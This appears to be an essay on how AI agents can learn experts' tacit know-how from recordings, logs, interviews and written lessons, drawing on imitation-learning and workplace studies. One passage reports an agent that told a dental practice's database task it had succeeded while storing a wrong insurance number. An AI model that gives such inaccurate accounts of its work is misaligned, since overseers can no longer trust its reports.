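A longer history sometimes reveals hidden facts indirectly. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline ticket pricing. The experts who set the profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that are missing from the data. A learner can infer something about the season from earlier prices, and so imitate the experts better. It should not imitate the effect of fluctuating operating costs, which also affect prices but which the experts don't know when they set the margins.

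Shao and colleagues separate the two by using older parts of the history that the current noise cannot have affected. This assumes that the noise fades after a known time and is simply added to the expert's chosen action. Those assumptions are reasonable for some prices, but they are harder to justify for a choice between two repairs. History can still help with the copier in a simpler way. If M17 stands in a damp basement and had corrosion last spring, part A is more likely to be the cause than it would seem from the code alone.

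### Steps an expert does not need

An expert who already has a piece of information never demonstrates how to obtain it. Weihs and colleagues give an extreme example. An agent faces four doors. One of them opens only with a code, which the agent could discover by trial and error, and always gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of these gives a reward of 2 and the other two a penalty of 2, and their positions change from one round to the next. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and goes straight to it. A learner without that knowledge ends up choosing among the unlocked doors at random, and on average it gets

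*(2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.67*

The student would do better to work out the code and collect a reward of 1 every time, but the teacher never approached that door. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable", and *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) attributes the problem to the expert having no reason to demonstrate the exploration needed.

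A technician who sees the corrosion as soon as she opens the copier likewise records no step called "inspect part A". An agent that advises customers remotely would need an equivalent step, such as asking for a photograph, but could not learn it from her log. Mammadov and colleagues address this in simulations by training the teacher to use only information that the learner will also have. An employer could try something similar by having an experienced technician diagnose faults by telephone, with the same records as the agent, so that the log would include the questions she asked.

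### Cleared faults and return visits

An agent could try to learn from results instead of copying what technicians did. If the log shows whether each repair worked, the agent can prefer the repairs that worked most often. In the Eureka tip, however, replacing part B clears the fault temporarily even when corrosion is the real cause, because the technician moves part A while replacing B.

The table compares three rules that an agent might learn, using the same 100 calls. It assumes that replacing B temporarily clears the fault on all 70 corroded machines, while cleaning A does nothing for the other 30.

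| Rule | Fault gone when the call closes | Fault gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean A | 70 | 70 |
| Always replace B | 100 | 30 |
| Clean A if the photograph shows corrosion, otherwise replace B | 100 | 93 |

Always replacing B clears every fault, although it is the worst of the three rules. The rule that uses the photograph also clears every fault, so the two look the same in the log. An agent trained on these results would learn to order an expensive part for every machine, and more data of the same kind would make this mistake look better supported.

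To correct this, the company has to connect each repair with later visits to the same machine. A classical event log makes this awkward because it assigns every event to exactly one case. In the invented log, each case is a call, so calls 501 and 519 look like two unrelated successes. Sorting the events by machine shows that the fault on M17 returned 21 days after the technician replaced part B.

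But sorting by machine also causes problems. According to *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026), forcing each event into a single case can duplicate events or mix unrelated ones. If a technician ordered parts for a customer's two copiers at once, a log sorted by machine would show the order twice, and a log sorted by customer would mix the two repairs together as if they were one job. An object-centric event log avoids this by letting one event refer to several things, such as a call, a machine and a customer.

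Somebody must still decide how long to wait for a fault to return. If the company counts only faults that return within two weeks, it will still count call 501 as a success. If it waits a year, it will blame technicians for faults that have nothing to do with their repairs. Some harm will not appear in the service log, such as when a customer gives up and buys a copier from another company.

Office work has the same problem when an agent's own report is the only evidence of success. In one test by Reintjes and colleagues, an agent adding a new patient to a dental practice's database reported success and returned a plausible record, but it had stored the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. The researchers caught the error by comparing the database before and after the run and checking the changes against what the task allowed. A real practice might not find out until an insurer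 rejected a claim weeks later, and its log would then contain a completed task and an apparently separate billing problem.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks present another difficulty. Suppose that an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, that its errors are independent and that one error ruins the job. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would be about 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises the encouraging side of this arithmetic, which is that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task that a model can finish.

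When an agent has learned by imitation, one error may lead to another. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a mistake can take the learner into a situation that the expert rarely or never encountered. With few or no examples to follow there, the learner is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from familiar situations.

If the agent has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step, and gets every step wrong after that, it will on average get 37 of 100 steps wrong, and 114 of 200. If it could recover immediately from each error, it would average only one wrong step in 100 and two in 200. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that, in theory, when actions come from a fixed set of options, the harm from simple imitation grows at most with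 the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can at most quadruple the harm.

Mistakes can do much more harm when movements vary continuously. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), robots that learned by simple imitation, one movement at a time, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts across 51 tasks. Robots that predicted several movements at once did better. Clicking through a form is more like choosing from a fixed set, so the danger is probably smaller for office work than these results suggest.

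The 37% figure is not a forecast for current agents either, since an agent that checks its work can correct an error before it causes others. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that language models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in the text they are working from. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect.

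An agent could learn to recover from mistakes by watching people do it, but demonstrations seldom include this. Hu and colleagues examined DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations, and found recovery from a mistake in only 3.68% of the episodes. They report that the best specialised systems hang a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time, even after more than 5,000 demonstrations, and attribute this to the demonstrations being mostly successes without mistakes.

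Experts make few mistakes, and people recording a demonstration try to do everything right. Reintjes and colleagues deliberately used recordings of this kind. If a clerk never opens the wrong patient's file, the recording won't show how to undo a change made to it.

Logs of ordinary work show more of how people correct mistakes because nobody selects only the days when work went well. They contain reversed payments, reopened tickets and second visits. These entries rarely identify the mistake that made them necessary, so an agent has to connect them with earlier events before it can learn from them. For example, a reader can recognize call 519 as a recovery only if they know that the technician was correcting the repair made on call 501.

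## Learning know-how from what experts do

Recordings leave out much of what experts know, but what they capture may still be enough to teach a large part of the job. Developers use recordings to train a model to imitate the recorded actions, or have a model read them and write guidance for whoever does the work next.

Suppose a company has records of 2,000 refund requests and of what an experienced clerk did with each. Imitation training would go roughly like this:

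1. A program splits the records into pairs. Each pair contains what the clerk could see at one moment and what she did next.
2. The model receives what she could see and assigns a probability to each possible next action.
3. The program calculates a penalty, −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the clerk's actual action. If *P* was 0.1 the penalty is 2.3, and if it was 0.9 the penalty is only 0.1.
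4. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for all the pairs, often several times.

The clerk's habits end up in the weights, where nobody can read them.

To get written guidance, the company gives a few hundred of the cases to a language model and has it write a description of how the clerk decides. The description might be that she approves refunds up to about £50 and always apologises first. A person or another model then follows this text. The weights stay the same, and a manager who notices a wrong limit can correct it. But imitation training can also pick up regularities that nobody has described, which written guidance can't pass on. Neither method can recover a fact that the clerk used if nothing in the records indicates it.

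### A chat tool trained on the best support staff

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied imitation training in a workplace. They had data on 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. Staff spent most of a typical 40-minute chat finding out what was wrong. During 2020 and 2021, 1,636 of the staff got a tool that followed the chat and suggested replies and links to internal documents. They could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

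The tool's supplier had further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats. The supplier labelled the chats with their outcomes, such as whether the customer's problem was resolved and how long that took, and gave chats by top-performing staff extra weight in training.

Two trainers introduced people to the tool in small online sessions, so members of the same team started using it at different times. About 5% of an average team had it in October 2020, and about 70% did by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how people's output changed when they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for people without it. Because managers chose who went first and may have favoured their best people, the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when each team first got the tool. The effect on chat length was nearly the same, and the gain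 in solved problems was larger.

People with the tool solved 0.30 more problems per hour, 15% more than the average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth gained 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New staff with the tool performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

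One would expect this pattern if the tool spread the habits of top performers, who had little to learn from their own habits. The text of the chats also suggests that the tool spread these habits. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the chats of high and low performers had a similarity of 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. For comparison, a top performer's own chats from before and after getting the tool had a similarity of only 0.67. Less skilled staff also changed their wording more than top performers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the wording of a chat also depends on what customers ask about.

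Occasional outages showed whether people had learned anything they could use without the tool. During outages, their chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they first got it. The reduction was larger the longer they had used the tool. It appeared among people who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on those days. Still, the shorter chats suggest that people had learned something, because they would probably have slowed down again if they had only been pasting in suggestions.

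What they had learned is less clear. The tool also improved their English and found relevant documents, and the supplier had separately trained it to prefer replies that expressed empathy. No group received a version trained on average performers, so the study cannot separate the value of the best people's habits from these other benefits. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, describes the earlier results as consistent with the spread of better workers' practices. It also found signs that AI help can disrupt the way top performers work.

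### Steps written from tutoring conversations

The support tool's knowledge stayed in its weights. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a model write out what it found and compared the result with experts' accounts of their own work.

The researchers used online tutoring chats in which a child in grades one to five makes a mistake in mathematics. An earlier team had assembled 700 of these chats, each with an inexperienced tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. That team had also interviewed four expert teachers and condensed their accounts into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. The last two steps each came with a list of about ten options, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.

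Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. The version they later showed to novices had eight steps, in which the tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the child's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, offers an example, encourages another attempt, checks that the child has understood, and ends with praise. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a version without seeing any conversations, and one based on the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' own.

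In the first experiment, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes with each kind of guidance and with none. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, people who had never tutored mathematics read one set of steps, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. Each group had 85 to 99 people after exclusions. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues subtracted each score from the expert teacher's score for the same mistake.

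| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices: remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, any number | 0.716 | −0.088 |

In the first experiment, the unrestricted steps from the conversations scored 0.246 points higher than the experts' own steps. In the second, novices who read those unrestricted steps scored slightly higher on average than the experts. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so the result does not establish that the novices equalled the experts, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. These novices also scored 0.517 points higher than novices who read the experts' steps, a statistically significant difference.

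### How much of this was tacit knowledge

Cho and colleagues conclude that their results reaffirm Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, and that language models can help with the telling. The individual scores support something more modest. The advantage of 0.246 is an average of three differences, for caring, usefulness and sounding human:

*(0.448 + 0.170 + 0.119) ÷ 3 = 0.246*

Caring accounts for about 60% of the total, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices, the advantage in caring was 0.818 points, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant. The second of the eight steps tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices who had read it opened with a phrase such as "Good try". In the experts' three steps, encouragement is only one option in a long list.

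Expert teachers could surely have said that encouraging a child helps. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, or the researchers who condensed their accounts may have given it little weight. This would make it what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could put into words but happen not to.

Part of the advantage may also have come from the form of the guidance. The experts' steps are largely categories for describing a decision, whereas the eight steps are instructions that a beginner can follow in order. When GPT-4o had to fit its guidance into three steps, novices who read it did no better than those who read the experts' version.

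The scoring is also open to doubt. The expert teachers' own replies scored 0.675 points below those that GPT-4o wrote with the steps from the conversations. By subtraction, they scored only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o's unguided replies, although in one published example the unguided model gave the child the answer. The scale may therefore miss much of what makes the teachers experts. GPT-4o also wrote the steps, wrote the replies in the first experiment and scored everything, so its scores may have favoured its own style.

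As a check, Cho and colleagues had Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rescore the replies, and the results were similar. They also repeated the whole first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the steps from the conversations again beat the experts' steps. But these steps did not differ significantly from ones written without any conversations. The newer models could apparently write equally good advice from what they had learned in training, so it is unclear whether the experts' behaviour taught them anything. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote steps that did worse than the experts'.

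Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Overall, their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order). Agreement was closer on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). This is good support for the scores on tone, but weaker support for those on what would help a child understand.

Two further tests suggest that GPT-4o learned something from the conversations besides tone. In one, Cho and colleagues replaced the steps with general teaching tips from two college websites. Overall scores hardly changed, but the steps from the conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than the two sets of tips. In the other, they varied how many conversations GPT-4o read. The resulting replies were unstable and scored at or below the experts' level when it read one to three, but stayed above that level when it read many more. Eventually,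 adding conversations made no further difference.

No child answered these replies, so the study did not measure whether anyone learned mathematics. The task also suited the method better than most jobs would, because the expert teachers wrote their replies from the same few lines of text that the model received. They could not see the child's face or worksheet, so they had no cues that the model lacked.

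### Training agents to operate computers

An agent that works through a screen has to choose where to click and what to type. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, with an average of 18.6 steps per task. A raw recording can contain thousands of small events, so a program merged key presses into text and mouse movements into clicks. It then paired each action with an image of the screen. For clicks, it used the last distinct image from before the mouse started to move, because an image from the moment of the click would have shown the pointer already on the button and revealed where to click.

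An agent trained only to imitate these pairs completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks with scripts that check the outcome. Wang and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write reasoning for every recorded step. The model compared the screen before and after the action, considered the goal and the earlier steps, and explained why the action made sense. Training skipped steps where the person had made a mistake, but the reasoning for later steps could mention the mistake and correct it.

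With this added reasoning and several other changes to the training, an agent trained on about as many recordings completed 18.5% of the tasks. In a smaller comparison, replacing short reasoning with longer reasoning that included checks for errors raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. The agent did nearly as well (16.9%) when it stated only its actions during the test, so the written reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making the recordings easier to learn from. The largest model, trained on more data, completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test.

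People can make the same click for many reasons, and a written reason shows the agent which features of the screen mattered. But a model guessed these reasons, because nobody had asked the people why they clicked. The guess is probably right when the reason is on the screen, for example when a form shows an empty required field. If a clerk avoids a supplier because a colleague warned her about it, the model will have to make up a reason, and the agent will learn that instead.

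Many companies have training videos but no record of the clicks in them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes a method that might help. Researchers trained a model on a few recordings of the game Minecraft that included the players' actions, until it could infer an action from the change on the screen. The model then labelled a much larger collection of internet videos with actions, and a second model learned from these videos to carry out long tasks such as mining diamonds.

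Developers have since found ways to depend less on recordings of people. *SCALECUA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *UI-Mate* (2026), from a team at Tencent, first trains a model to imitate filtered recordings, many of which show agents' own attempts, and then applies reinforcement learning. Its larger version scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in the same comparison. People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld tasks, according to *SCALECUA*.

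Human demonstrations no longer limit an agent's general computer skills, such as finding a menu or moving figures between programs. The agent can practise these as often as necessary because a program can check the result. It can practise an office's unwritten rules this way only after somebody who knows them has written the check.

### Showing an agent how a job is done

A recording may still be the easiest way to teach an agent a local procedure. *Work2Skill* (2026) applies the written-guidance method to recordings of people using computers. A model looks through the screen images, key presses and control names, rechecks the recording when something is unclear, and writes instructions an agent can follow without seeing the recording. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer tools that turn a recorded demonstration into a reusable skill.

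The researchers made 350 recordings, most only a minute or two long. They tested the instructions on the recorded tasks. For 64 personal and office tasks, they also tested the instructions on altered versions, such as a flight booking with a different destination, date and seat. The table shows how many of the 64 tasks two of the models completed in full.

| Model | Recorded task, without and with instructions | Altered task, without and with instructions |
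|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15, then 31 | 24, then 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27, then 32 | 29, then 35 |

GPT-5.5 gained much more on the recorded tasks than on the altered ones, so some of what it got from the instructions was probably specific to the example. Both models completed six more of the altered tasks, an encouraging but small gain. Partial scores also rose for both models and for two smaller ones.

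Some of the instructions contained the kind of detail an experienced user would pass on. The instructions for a restaurant booking included rechecking fields that might reset when the agent moved between pages, and dealing with the alternative restaurants before confirming the first choice. An agent with these instructions met all eight requirements of the task, but it scored 55 out of 100 with guidance that two earlier methods had produced from the same recording.

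The amount of detail in the recording also mattered. GPT-5.5's rate of fully completed tasks fell by 14 to 22 percentage points when the researchers withheld the selected screen images, the descriptions of controls or the key presses. Work2Skill mainly compared its instructions with having none, but Reintjes and colleagues found that instructions written by experts were better than instructions made from recordings. Recordings can therefore be useful even though they are a poor substitute for instructions from a willing expert.

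*UI-Mate* reports about the same relative gain as GPT-5.5 made on the recorded tasks. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration per task raised the rate of full success from 17.2% to 35.4%. But each demonstration was a successful run of the same task by a stronger agent, so the agent under test had in effect seen a solution. For 45 other tasks, the team prepared recordings of humans doing related but not identical tasks. These would better test whether an agent can learn a procedure, but the team left the overall results for later work.

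### Which know-how gets through

The knowledge that models learned from people in these studies came up often, left clear evidence in the record and had results that someone could score quickly.

Frequency matters because a learner needs examples. Suppose that an exception affects one case in 500. The probability that a sample of 320 cases contains no example of it is

*0.998³²⁰ ≈ 0.53*

A model that reads as many cases as GPT-4o did would therefore probably miss the exception. The three million chats in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data would contain about 6,000 examples of it. In their study, the support tool shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest, but it made no suggestions where it had too little training data.

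Staff already handled common problems well, so the tool could help most with problems that one person seldom saw but that came up regularly across the company. The Eureka database helped Xerox technicians in much the same way. An exception that is rare even across the company, such as a customer refilling a toner bottle with the wrong powder, is much less likely to appear in the training data often enough for a model to learn it.

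The support chats, tutoring conversations and screen recordings also contained most of what the experts were responding to. But a technician who notices corrosion inside a copier is responding to something that a chat or screen recording would not contain.

The measures of success were all available soon after the work. The support company counted problems solved and minutes spent, OSWorld's scripts inspected the final state of the computer, and GPT-4o scored each reply. None of these would detect the trouble that a quick answer about payroll caused at the end of the tax year, so a tool that learns from such scores may copy quick answers like that along with the good habits.

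The support company's product and its customers' questions were also fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that in a job that changes quickly, a tool trained on old chats could spread outdated practices. The best staff also followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The researchers warn that if top performers stop working out their own answers, later chats will contain fewer new solutions for the tool to learn, though they found no sign of such a decline during the period they studied.

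## Learning by asking people and by doing the job

When a recording doesn't show what an expert noticed or why she acted, the obvious next step is to ask her. The engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s depended on asking experts, because their programs applied rules that somebody first had to state. *Knowledge Engineering*, by the builders of MYCIN, gives one such rule from that program, which advised doctors on infections. If bacteria from a patient's blood are rod-shaped, react in a certain way to a stain, grow without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, they are probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9.

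Entering a rule like this was easy, but getting the rules from experts was slow. An engineer entered what the expert had told him, reran old cases and took any problems back to her. She then tried new cases until something else went wrong, and they repeated the process. Experts' general accounts of how they worked were unreliable. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, found that builders tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solved problems.

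Daniel Bobrow, who later helped build Eureka, and two colleagues described one of the successes (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986). Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to check that customers' computer orders were complete and to work out how the parts fitted together. The first version had about 750 rules in 1980, and the program eventually grew to about 3,500. Nearly half of the added rules refined what the program already knew, and the rest covered new machines or new tasks such as laying out cables. Digital almost cancelled the project three times, because people expected an "instant expert" and the early version kept making mistakes. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of orders for one family of computers.

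Real orders revealed gaps that the first round of questions had missed. The builders of MYCIN also found that correcting the program on a specific case was a good way to focus an expert's attention. A doctor who could not list all her rules could still see that a particular conclusion was wrong and explain why.

### What surgeons leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide, as well as what they do. Some methods have experts think aloud while they work. The critical decision method, which *BC Protocol* (2026) describes briefly, reconstructs their reasoning by asking about a past incident. An interviewer might ask a copier technician about one call where she cleaned part A, including what she saw first, what else she considered and what would have made her replace part B instead.

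Surgeons have measured how much such questions add. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were recognised as outstanding teachers in their department, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, an investigator went through the films with them and asked about their decisions. She used their answers to list the essential steps and decisions, then checked how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

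| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation. With years of practice, surgeons come to perform the basic steps without thinking and lose conscious access to them. This probably explains some of the omissions, such as how to turn the instrument, but the list also includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. Any surgeon could mention those steps, but may have thought them too obvious. Everything on the list came from interviews, so the percentages measure what the surgeons left unsaid while teaching, not knowledge they were unable to put into words at all.

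*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) repeated the exercise with an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. Three additional surgeons helped establish the list of steps. While teaching, the original three surgeons omitted on average 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, they described 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

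So a third of the steps were still missing after expert questioning, which is a good reason to interview several people. If three surgeons each missed 34% of the steps independently, the share that all three missed would be

*0.34³ ≈ 0.04*

or about 4%. Surgeons with similar training probably overlook many of the same things, so the real figure is likely to be higher. Both studies were also very small.

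The method is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours. A company would seldom spend that much time on an invoice clerk's job. A language model could greatly reduce the analyst's work by conducting the interview, identifying gaps and drafting the result. The result also no longer has to be a set of formal rules, since a model can use an explanation in ordinary language.

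Even when interviews are cheap, the interviewer may ask the wrong questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one model interviewed people and another used the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. The subtitle states the conclusion: "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies". Those interviews were about people rather than their jobs, but the same problem applies to a clerk who tells an agent she is careful, because the agent still doesn't know which refunds she would refuse.

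### Finding the person who knows

An agent has to find somebody who knows the answer before it can ask a good question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees. The agent had to write a description of a database table, including what each column meant. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the agent and the employees.

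The researchers first had a model write the complete description. They gave it to one employee, whom they called patient zero, and let each fact spread to colleagues the way an infection does, with people becoming less likely to pass it on as time went by. Most employees ended up with a few facts or none. The agent knew the company's hierarchy but not who talked to whom. It started with a random employee at the bottom and repeated a cycle:

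1. It asked a question about the table.
2. It added the answer to its draft, scored the draft out of 10 and listed what was missing.
3. It decided whether to continue with the same employee or try another. If somebody had mentioned a colleague who might know more, that colleague went to the top of its list.

The agent's final description mentioned every column in 820 of 864 runs (94.9%). It often managed this without speaking to patient zero, whom it reached in 48% of runs in the smallest companies and 14% in the largest. Its descriptions were about equally faithful to the original whether or not it had reached patient zero. Informal contacts reduced the average number of conversations the agent needed from about 36 in companies without any to about 15 in the best-connected companies.

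The 94.9% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent had the column names from the start and mentioning them shows little about what it learned. The other measures were more mixed. A model rated the descriptions against the originals, giving them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.7 for coherence, and a measure of matching words averaged only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

More importantly, the experiment tests whether an agent can collect scattered knowledge. Every fact was first written as text, and each simulated employee received its share in its instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent can get people to express what they have never put into words, such as hand movements a surgeon no longer notices.

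Scattered knowledge is still a problem. At the subsidiary where each plant has its own invoice specialist, an agent might assemble the full list by following referrals from one clerk to the next, even if no clerk knew all of it. Real clerks would be busy, though, and some would confidently give out-of-date answers. Zuin and colleagues say that their employer, Kunumi, has begun trying the agent with its employees and that documentation has improved, but they give no figures.

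### Turning interviews into rules and exceptions

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a commercial system that combines interviews with existing work records. Shanghai Kupas Technology, which sells the system, published the report with Tongji University in September. The software first breaks each case into its context, the cues the expert noticed, her judgement, her actions, the limits on what she was allowed to do, and the outcome. If a diagnosis lacks an important measurement, someone looks for it in the records or asks the expert.

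The system then turns the cases into entries that an agent can look up. These include:

- **Rules** state when a judgement or action applies, and when it does not.
- **Negative examples** record a mistake or failure and how to correct it.
- **Corner cases** describe unusual situations in which a normal rule may fail, even if nobody has yet made a mistake there.

The toner change that seemed to fix light copies would be a good negative example, and the part whose corrosion looks like another part's failure would be a corner case. Other entries contain prohibitions, good practice and complete procedures.

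A rule's conditions matter as much as the rule itself. One of the report's examples is an instruction to verify the facts before assigning a cause, except when an emergency procedure applies. If the software dropped the exception while shortening the text, an agent would follow the rule even in an emergency. When the agent doesn't know whether a condition holds, it is supposed to ask rather than assume. In disputes about workplace injuries, for example, it must find out what kind of insurance is involved before applying a compensation rule.

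For the evaluation, the company selected 20 users at random from those who had given permission. Their 1,576 files yielded 13,113 entries. A language model gave each answer to 177 professional questions a score out of 100. The underlying model averaged 70.63 on its own, 79.75 when it could search the original files, and 89.58 when it used the entries made from those files.

The last two scores are the most informative to compare, because both agents used the same material. They suggest that organising the material helped, at least as scored by a model. But no human graded the answers, and the agent with the organised entries beat both others on 176 of the 177 questions. Such a consistent lead may partly reflect a bias in the scoring model towards structured answers. The agent with the organised entries was also slower, taking 57 seconds on average, against 34 for the one that searched the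 files.

It is also unclear how much of the material was tacit. One user, who worked on high blood pressure, supplied two published medical guidelines and a list of database fields. A mediator of injury disputes supplied only two interview files, which is much closer to learning from an expert. The system turned these files into 167 entries, but the scores do not show whether the entries contained anything she had not already said plainly. For eight of the users, the system compared and scored 818 candidate entries, of which people verified nine.

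### Storing a lesson and using it

A written lesson helps only if the agent recalls it at the right moment. *Narrow and Deep*, an October study by Joo and Kim (2026), tested this at a plant in South Korea that produces the very dry air some factories need. Its operators keep a journal of incidents and the lessons they learned from them. One lesson was that a status signal can indicate normal operation while the drying unit is in an abnormal cycle.

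The researchers prepared a text of about 45,000 characters on the plant's sensors, equipment and operating lessons, and gave it to the agent with every task. They chose four past incidents for agents to diagnose from the plant's records. The lesson of each incident was either part of this text, supplied alongside it as the original journal entry, or available only in the journal, which the agent could search or open. They tested four models with openly available weights, ranging from 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

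The table gives the average scores for all four models. A score of 1 means full marks, and bonus points could raise a score slightly above that.

| Incident | Lesson in main text | Journal entry supplied | Lesson only in journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drying unit oscillates | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.642 |
| Shutdowns at low airflow | 1.019 | 1.023 | 0.856 |
| Unit repeatedly stops itself | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.291 |
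| Settings changed from outside | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.396 |

The plant's staff had already added the lessons of the first two incidents to its main descriptions. For those incidents, every model used the lesson when it was in the main text. When it was only in the journal, the largest model, GLM-5.2, was almost the only one to find it. Agents used the search tool four times across 24 attempts, and GLM-5.2 ran all three searches that returned the crucial sentence.

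Storing the lesson in a searchable journal therefore did not help most of the agents. To use it, an agent had to suspect that the journal contained something relevant, search for it with suitable words and recognise the right entry. An agent that doesn't know a normal status signal can mislead has no reason to search when it sees one. Xerox technicians avoided this problem by writing their notes on the relevant page of the manual.

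A company could give every agent the whole journal, but at this plant the journal and related documents already total about 1.5 million characters. It could also run a search automatically for every case instead of letting the agent decide whether to search. Joo and Kim prefer adding each lesson to the main text, which grows much more slowly. Somebody then has to decide what the lesson of each incident is and keep the text in good order. When the researchers shuffled the text's sentences, the average score across a wider set of nine tasks fell from 0.777 to 0.685.

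The main text helped only where it contained what the task required. In three tasks whose answers it stated, agents avoided the most tempting mistake 45 to 70 percentage points more often than when they had only the names and units of the measurements. In two tasks whose lessons it lacked, the change was small, so reading a good description of the plant did not lead agents to work out the missing lessons themselves. These results come from one plant, and a language model scored them, but the pattern is plausible.

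### A newcomer's first two days

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, January 2026) presents Trainee-Bench, a test that puts agents in the position of a trainee who has to find things out on the job. It has 50 simulated workplace scenarios with two to six tasks each, such as auditing transactions, repairing links or planning an advertising campaign. The agent has to search files or question simulated colleagues for passwords, manuals and unwritten instructions that it needs but was not given. Sometimes it must interrupt its work to attend a meeting where someone assigns another task.

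The best model in the original comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 35% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, each completed 23%. A revised version of the paper added GLM-5, a 2026 model, which completed 45%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what agents can do at the end of 2026.

On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 when it had to work out its own approach. Several rounds of reflecting on its own attempts added only 0.04, but increasingly detailed hints from people raised its score to 0.83. GPT-4o could evidently do most of the work once it knew how to approach it. However, the hints came from people who understood the tasks and offered the crucial insights unprompted, whereas a trainee usually has to realise that she needs help and find the right person to ask. GPT-4o also dates from 2024,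 and newer models may explore much better.

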